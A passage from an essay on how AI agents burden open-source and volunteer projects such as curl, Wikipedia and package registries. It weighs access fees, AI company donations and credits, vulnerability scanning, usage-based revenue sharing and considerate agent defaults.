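In the roughly three weeks the agents worked, curl's contributors merged more than 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes that the rewrites lacked. Some of those fixes may not apply to a Rust version, but Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the team had confirmed in 2026. A faithful translation would keep the other 67 and might add new ones.

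Stenberg acknowledges that agents could translate each of curl's changes as it appears, about 11 a day. At $8,600 to translate the whole program, this might not cost much. But the copy would then rely on curl's users to notice problems and on curl's maintainers to decide what to do about them. If enough people moved to the copy, they would report bugs there instead, and somebody would have to read the reports. This part of *U* still takes considerable work. Agents may eventually do more of it, as they already do at curl, and a copy with few users might need little of it.

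### Who else the gates keep out

Barriers against AI crawlers can also block users they weren't meant to stop. In March 2026 The Signpost reported that the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and Reddit were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their pages because they feared AI companies would take the material from its Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, called the worry understandable but unfounded. Wikipedia's editors often cite archived copies of news articles, so these limits can make Wikipedia harder to check.

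Longpre points out in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* that researchers, journalists, security monitors and some tools for disabled people also depend on crawlers. A blind reader whose agent opens pages and reads them aloud may look exactly like a bot. Wikimedia's rate limits blocked requests from the Wiki Education Dashboard, a tool for classes that write Wikipedia articles. An engineer added an exception, but the tool's developer still found blocked requests afterwards, according to the bug report *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching*.

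Fees also favour big companies. The starting price for Enterprise's live stream, $100,000 a year, is trivial for Google but roughly a researcher's salary. Noroozian and colleagues warn that if developers have to buy good data, the ability to build AI will concentrate in a few rich companies. Those companies can also keep the data they collected before the restrictions began. Measures that volunteers support as a defence against big AI companies may therefore protect those companies from competitors.

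Wikimedia offers its content for free but says its infrastructure costs money to run. Petrillo and Müller say the foundation expects heavy users to support the servers in proportion to their use, but considers putting Wikipedia behind a wall contrary to its mission. Wikimedia Enterprise gives the Internet Archive free access and offers the same to research and community projects on request.

This answers part of the objection well, because somebody pays for every request and a free service overloaded by scrapers is open to no one. Hess and Ostrom's distinction between a text and the printed book that carries it helps separate fair charges from enclosure. A fee for a live stream pays for something that can run out, and it leaves the text available to people who can't afford the stream. When a newspaper blocks an archive, or a site forbids training on answers that volunteers gave away, the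 restriction applies to words that copying would not use up. Newspapers have a defence that Wikipedia lacks, because they pay their writers and rely on selling what they write.

Exceptions on request protect only people who know they exist, apply and persuade an engineer. Small hosts may not have anyone to read the applications. The Signpost reports that the foundation and its endowment together held more than half a billion dollars in assets by mid-2026. The foundation can afford more generous exceptions than a volunteer who pays for one server out of pocket.

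### Who receives the money

None of the money from these charges goes directly to the people who wrote the material. Wikimedia Enterprise's income goes to the Wikimedia Foundation, Stack Overflow's to its owner, and pay-per-crawl fees to whoever runs the website. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, object that a few rich companies are turning volunteers' work into private models worth billions, and they argue for a settlement that involves more of the people concerned.

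Paying Wikipedia's editors individually would achieve little at current prices. Dividing Enterprise's profit for the year to June 2025 among the 273,000 people who edit in a month would give each of them $14. Someone would also have to decide whether a person who wrote a long article deserves more than one who spent years removing vandalism. Noroozian and colleagues see a deeper problem in that material made by many people often has no single owner who could accept payment for everyone. Spending the money on servers and editing tools at least benefits all editors.

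Book authors have done better than volunteer contributors because they kept their rights. Williams estimates that AI companies have paid the people behind their training data a total in the low billions of dollars, most of it from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Wikipedia's editors and Stack Overflow's contributors have already licensed their work for anyone to reuse, which leaves them little to bargain with.

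A site that sells access to volunteers' work also risks upsetting the volunteers. After Stack Overflow announced its agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. The licence allowed the site to keep the existing answers, so users could withhold only future ones.

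## Ways agent developers could pay or give back

Access charges mostly pay whoever runs the servers, so AI companies that want to support the people who write and maintain free software have to do it another way. Since January 2026, several companies have collectively made a few large donations, offered thousands of free subscriptions and scanned hundreds of projects for security flaws. Economists have proposed a more regular arrangement in which AI companies would share their revenue with maintainers according to how much agents use each package.

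### Gifts of money

Anthropic gave the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, a gift Willison (2026) dates to 13 January 2026. Most of it is for security, but the foundation is also spending some on its Developer in Residence programme, community grants and keeping PyPI online.

In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money. On 7 April the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which hosts hundreds of projects, announced $1.5 million from Anthropic for servers, security and community support.

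Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also reports $4 million in direct donations to open source security organisations. That sum probably includes the Apache gift and may include part of the Linux Foundation money, so all these gifts total between $15.5 million and $19.5 million.

Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 funding survey, which estimated that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source. About 86 percent of that was the labour of employees and contractors, and the rest, roughly $1.1 billion, was cash. The AI companies' gifts come to between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of the cash. They come to about a quarter of 1 percent of the total at most, even counting the two-year Python gift as a single year's money, but that comparison is unfair to the companies because the gifts don't include staff labour. Google and Microsoft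 pay a lot of people to work on open source, and many such workers improve software that their own employers need.

### Free subscriptions and credits

In February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Open Source, which offers up to 10,000 maintainers and contributors six free months of its most expensive consumer subscription. Dataconomy reported that applications would close on 30 June, but the current terms have no closing date. At $200 a month, the price when the program launched, 10,000 six-month subscriptions would be worth $12 million. That figure overstates the gift, because some recipients would never have bought a subscription and Anthropic's costs are lower than its prices.

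Under Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, a maintainer can qualify for a subscription with 200,000 downloads a month or 500 dependent repositories, among other routes. People who fall short can still apply if they maintain something that many projects quietly rely on. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion, and applicants cannot appeal. The subscription has no cash value and doesn't renew automatically, and Anthropic may name recipients publicly.

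OpenAI runs a similar programme. Its *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* offer a temporary ChatGPT Pro subscription that includes the Codex agent, credits for automated maintenance work and, for some projects, a security tool. The benefits have no fixed duration and no cash value. GitHub has added $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding to its Secure Open Source Fund, according to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort*, which doesn't give separate figures for the credits and the funding.

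Anthropic announced the largest single commitment, $35 million in Claude credits, in August 2026. The credits go to organisations that help maintainers patch flaws or automate the patching, starting with a few large pilot grants. Including the subscriptions, the credits and tools Anthropic has promised have a list price of about $47 million, more than twice the cash that all seven companies have given.

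Free access to an agent can save a maintainer hours on tests, documentation or a tedious upgrade. But it provides no income, so it doesn't let a volunteer give up a day of paid work for the project. It also serves as marketing, since a maintainer who has relied on an agent for six months may well pay to keep using it when the free access ends.

### Free scanning

AI companies have also given labour, mainly by searching open source code for vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and released fixes for 629, about one in eight of those reported. This share should rise because fixes lag behind reports, but thousands of findings were still waiting to be dealt with.

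Anthropic takes on some of the checking by paying six outside security firms to reproduce findings and write the reports. The firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. A finding counts as valid even if the project's maintainers would choose not to fix it, which helps explain why curl's team was much less impressed by the scan of its own code. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for every finding.

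If each of the 5,087 reports took a project 1.5 to 12 hours to assess, as reports to curl did in 2025, assessing them all would take between 7,600 and 61,000 hours. That is a year of full-time work for roughly 4 to 33 people, not counting the time to write fixes. Other projects may need more or less time per report than curl, but the estimate gives an idea of how much work a free scan can create.

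Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck and introduces OSS Scanner, which skips it. Projects that sign up get reports sooner, each with a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and possible patches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, notes that the reports may contain mistakes. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This makes it a poor fit for lone maintainers who are behind on reports, although they probably need help the most.

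Other organisations can find flaws but not fix them. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70. He also quotes a security chief who heard from banks that were finding vulnerabilities with AI but weren't equipped to fix them. At least five industry groups formed within two months in 2026 to speed up repairs.

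Cash gives the recipient more choice about how to use the technology, since a team that runs its own scan can decide which code to search and when to stop. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how Anthropic's donation let the foundation scan its projects itself. Its security team had already analysed scans of two projects and found the results specific and detailed enough to be useful.

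### Sharing revenue by package use

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies pay maintainers a share of subscription revenue based on how much their packages are used. A platform would record which packages its agents load, an auditor would check the counts, and the platform would divide the money accordingly. Platforms already meter their agents' work in detail, so recording package use should add little expense.

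Deciding how to count use is harder, because the method affects who gets paid. Suppose an AI company sets aside $100,000 for a month in which its agents build 1,000 applications. Of these, 600 use a chart package that a company maintains, and 400 use the calendar package from the earlier example. The calendar package needs a time-zone package, which one volunteer maintains and no application loads directly. Agents working on the calendar applications often start in a fresh workspace, so they download the calendar and time-zone packages 2,000 times each. Agents download the chart package only 1,000 times.

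One way to pay for the whole dependency tree is to let each application direct an equal $100 and have a package keep half and pass half to the packages it needs. The three ways of counting then give:

| Payment by | Charts | Calendar | Time zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Direct imports | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Whole dependency tree | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

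Paying by downloads rewards the packages that agents fetch wastefully, and maintainers would earn less if an agent kept local copies. Paying by direct imports leaves out the volunteer whose code makes the calendar work. The tree rule includes the volunteer, but its 50 percent split is arbitrary. No formula based on use can account for how much maintenance each package needs. Time-zone rules change every year, while the chart package may hardly need attention.

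The pool would also have to be large. If a million subscribers pay $20 a month and the company shares 1 percent, the pool is $200,000 a month. Split equally among 10,000 packages, that is $20 each, and most would get less because use is so uneven. Paying 1,000 maintainers $5,000 a month would take $5 of each subscriber's $20, a quarter of the company's revenue. Even that would not meet the condition in the Koren model if an agent's user had to bring in 84 percent of what a direct user does and that share came to more than $5 a month.

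### Fake use and hidden use

People already manipulate package registries for small rewards. Tea, which pays open source developers in cryptocurrency tokens, has attracted people who publish thousands of worthless packages to collect the tokens. Security researchers connected Tea to the IndonesianFoods campaign, which reached more than 150,000 npm packages according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. The timeline also lists 128 packages with names that AI models tend to invent. Together they drew 121,539 downloads in about half a year, and a scheme that paid by downloads would have paid whoever had registered the names.

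Download counts are easy to inflate. A script that fetches a package five times a minute produces 216,000 downloads in 30 days, enough to pass the threshold for Claude for Open Source. Anthropic's terms let it disqualify people for this or for faking dependents or contributors. A reviewer can spot odd cases among 10,000 applicants, but would struggle to check millions of packages that each earn a few cents.

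Paying for the whole tree creates other temptations. The calendar package's maintainer could copy the time-zone code into the calendar package, which many licences allow, and keep the whole $40,000. The maintainer could also split off nine tiny packages and depend on those too. If the ten dependencies shared their half equally, the time-zone volunteer would get $2,000 instead of $20,000.

Music services have a partial answer to fake use. SoundCloud pays some artists from their own listeners' fees instead of dividing one pool by total plays. If agent subscriptions followed the same rule, a fraudster with a $20 subscription could send a worthless package only the 20 cents from that subscription, however many times an agent installed it. The rule would not solve the problem of stolen accounts or of the time-zone package's missing $18,000.

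Some use leaves no trace that a platform could count. A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in a project, and for a language such as JavaScript it covers the whole dependency tree. But it usually doesn't list curl when curl came with the operating system. It also doesn't record when an agent writes its own version of a function after learning from a package's code during training. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may pay no subscription, which would leave no revenue to share.

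### Leaving the bill to rivals

Even if the counting worked, each AI company would be better off if its rivals paid. Suppose every $1 million spent on maintenance saves each of four companies $400,000 in failed tasks and security problems. The money is well spent, because together they save $1.6 million. But a company that pays the $1 million alone loses $600,000.

If all four pay $250,000, each comes out $150,000 ahead. If one stops paying while the other three continue, it comes out $300,000 ahead because it still benefits from their payments. So each has a reason to drop out, as each herder on Hardin's pasture had a reason to keep adding animals. A company could avoid this problem by promising to pay only if the others do. The joint grant to the Linux Foundation shows that rivals can agree on a single gift, although $12.5 million is a small commitment compared with a permanent share of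 revenue.

### Levies, public funds, foundations and sponsors

A levy prevents companies from leaving others to pay, at least within one country. In Germany, manufacturers and importers of devices such as copiers and phones already pay a levy for private copying, which collecting societies distribute to authors and other rights holders. A government could charge a similar levy on AI subscriptions. At 0.1 percent of $100 billion in annual revenue, for example, it would raise $100 million a year, several times the known gifts. But companies would pass some of it on to customers, and the collecting society would still have to choose between the three ways of counting use. Most volunteer maintainers also don't belong to any society that could represent them.

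Staff at Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency choose which projects to fund, rather than relying on a count of use. The federal government started the agency in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, and it pays for specific maintenance work under contract. In 2023 it committed €1 million to GNOME, a desktop for Linux computers, for work that included security and accessibility. Its staff can choose an important but little-known project that a formula based on popularity would miss. They can also choose badly, and their budget depends on politicians. A 2025 feasibility study commissioned by GitHub proposed a European version with at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year, which is more than the highest estimate of the AI companies' cash gifts.

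Public money can carry conditions that a project won't accept. It's FOSS's *After Rejecting US Government's Aid Over DEI* reports that the Python Software Foundation turned down US government money over restrictions on diversity programmes, a few months before it accepted Anthropic's gift.

Pooled foundations depend less on the decisions of any one government or company. Alpha-Omega has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in total. The average grant is nearly $300,000, enough to pay someone for a year or two. Its staff can compare projects before choosing, but its donors give money for security, so a library that mainly needs someone to answer bug reports is unlikely to get a grant. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said in the March announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem of AI-generated reports, and praised OpenSSF for having people who can help process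 them.

Direct sponsorship is the simplest arrangement. Sentry, the software company where Whitacre worked, raised its annual giving from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026 and split the money among maintainers and foundations (Miricioiu, 2026, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*). Mitchell Hashimoto, who wrote Ghostty's strict AI rules, has promised the foundation behind the Zig programming language another $400,000 over two years. He writes in *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation* that he uses AI heavily and doesn't fully agree with Zig's ban on AI-written contributions, but respects the project's right to be different.

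An AI company might be less relaxed about a project that bans its product. Robertson (2026), in *What does open source sponsorship buy*, finds that a sponsor gets a board seat in one project and only its logo on a page in another. A project that gets most of its money from one AI company could find it harder to limit that company's agents, even if the donor never asks for anything. Having several smaller donors would reduce that risk, as would a contract that fixes the funding for several years.

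### Whether money produces maintenance

Studies of donations are not very encouraging. In *How to Not Get Rich* (2020), Overney and co-authors found 25,885 GitHub projects that asked for donations, and no clear evidence that receiving them changed how active a project was. In *Who, What, Why and How?* (2022), Zhang and co-authors studied 8,028 maintainers and 22,515 sponsorships on GitHub Sponsors, which lets people pay developers directly. Activity rose slightly after sponsorship and then faded, and most maintainers received less than they had hoped. The number of sponsors a maintainer attracted depended mainly on their social standing among developers.

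Shimada and co-authors also studied GitHub Sponsors in 2022 and found that sponsored developers were more active than others. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because active developers are more likely to find sponsors. Tidelift's 2024 survey has the same problem. It found that paid maintainers were 55 percent more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices, but companies may prefer to pay people who already work carefully.

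Most sponsorships are too small to test whether a salary would help, because an extra $20 a month doesn't give anyone more free time. OpenSSL is a better test. Companies began paying for full-time developers there after Heartbleed, a disastrous flaw, was discovered in 2014. The project had been close to dormant before then. James Walden compared its records from before and after Heartbleed and found large changes in its activity, code and working practices. Heartbleed also brought attention and new volunteers, so funding doesn't explain all of the change, but the work OpenSSL needed would have been hard to do in a few evenings a week.

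Economists worry that pay can crowd out the motives of people who used to work for free. In a 2006 study of Apache projects, Roberts, Hann and Slaughter found no sign that paid developers enjoyed the work less, but they did find that paid contributors cared less about using the software themselves. Payments can also upset the people who don't get them. In 2006 a group of Debian developers raised money to pay two release managers for the Linux distribution. Some volunteers objected and cut back their own work, and the next release came out about four months late. The delay had other possible causes, but the dispute shows why it matters who chooses the recipients and whether other volunteers consider the choice fair.

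The risk is probably smaller when money pays for tasks that volunteers avoid, such as sorting security reports or keeping servers running. It is greater when an outside formula ranks people who used to see each other as equals. Wikipedia's editors, who share the work on each article, would be especially hard to rank.

Recognition without money can help too. In Jana Gallus's experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, randomly chosen newcomers received a symbolic award. The share still active the following month was about 20 percent higher than in the comparison group. Revenue sharing might not provide this kind of recognition, since a scheme could pay a maintainer for years without the maintainer ever hearing from a user. AI companies could restore some of it by having agents name the packages they chose and link to the pages where maintainers ask for support. The npm installer already lists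 such links on request.

### How a considerate agent would work

Developers can also save volunteers work through their agents' default behaviour. The agent in the earlier calendar example can install packages from a copy its operator keeps instead of downloading them from the registry for every task. Many companies have kept such copies for years, and registry operators want more of them to do so. Similarly, an agent that needs thousands of Wikipedia articles should use the monthly bulk copy, though fetching three articles one at a time does no harm.

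The agent can prove who its operator is when it reads the package's website. A user-agent label is easy to fake, but an operator can publish a cryptographic key and have its agent sign every request with the matching private key. The website checks the signature and can then trust the operator's name. OpenAI introduced such signatures for ChatGPT's browsing agent in 2025. They protect a company from impersonators and tell a site whom to complain to. They don't help against an operator who leaves requests unsigned, and a site that blocks every signed agent gives operators a reason to stop signing.

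Before reporting the summer-time bug, the agent should search the project's open issues and pull requests. If someone has already reported the bug, adding a new test case to the existing discussion is more useful than filing another report. Duplicates are harder to find for security flaws, because the earlier report may be private. The US government's Gold Eagle programme, which Poireault describes, is meant to create a central clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a hash, a code computed from the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove that it had the finding by a certain date, but other people can't use it to check for duplicates, because a different description of the same flaw produces a different hash.

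If the bug is new, the agent can send a short report, a test that fails on the old code and a fix that passes. The Linux kernel project already asks for much of this in its instructions for AI assistants, and OSS Scanner supplies a demonstration and suggested patches. Whether the patches save time depends on their quality, and at curl most of the work still needed a person. An agent's operator can also limit how many reports it has open at once. Anthropic's policy is to pace its reports to suit maintainers. A stricter policy would hold back new minor findings until the project had dealt with the old ones, with an exception for anything dangerous.

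The agent also solved an obscure time-zone error that someone else will probably run into. With the developer's permission, it could remove the private code, check that the solution works in a small example and post both publicly. Stack Overflow for Agents, still in beta, is a trial of this idea. A good system would have the agent look for an existing answer and improve it, because many slightly different posts about one error would be as tiresome as duplicate bug reports. Companies may refuse permission, since even a short error message can reveal what software they run.

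Agent developers have more reason to build in some of these habits than others. Keeping local copies of packages makes an agent faster and cheaper to run, so many will do it anyway. Searching for duplicates and writing a shorter report take computing time but mainly benefit the maintainer. Developers could still make both the default, and defaults have a large effect, as the spread of Claude Code's automatic credit line showed. Maintainers can encourage these habits by giving priority to reports from agents that follow them.
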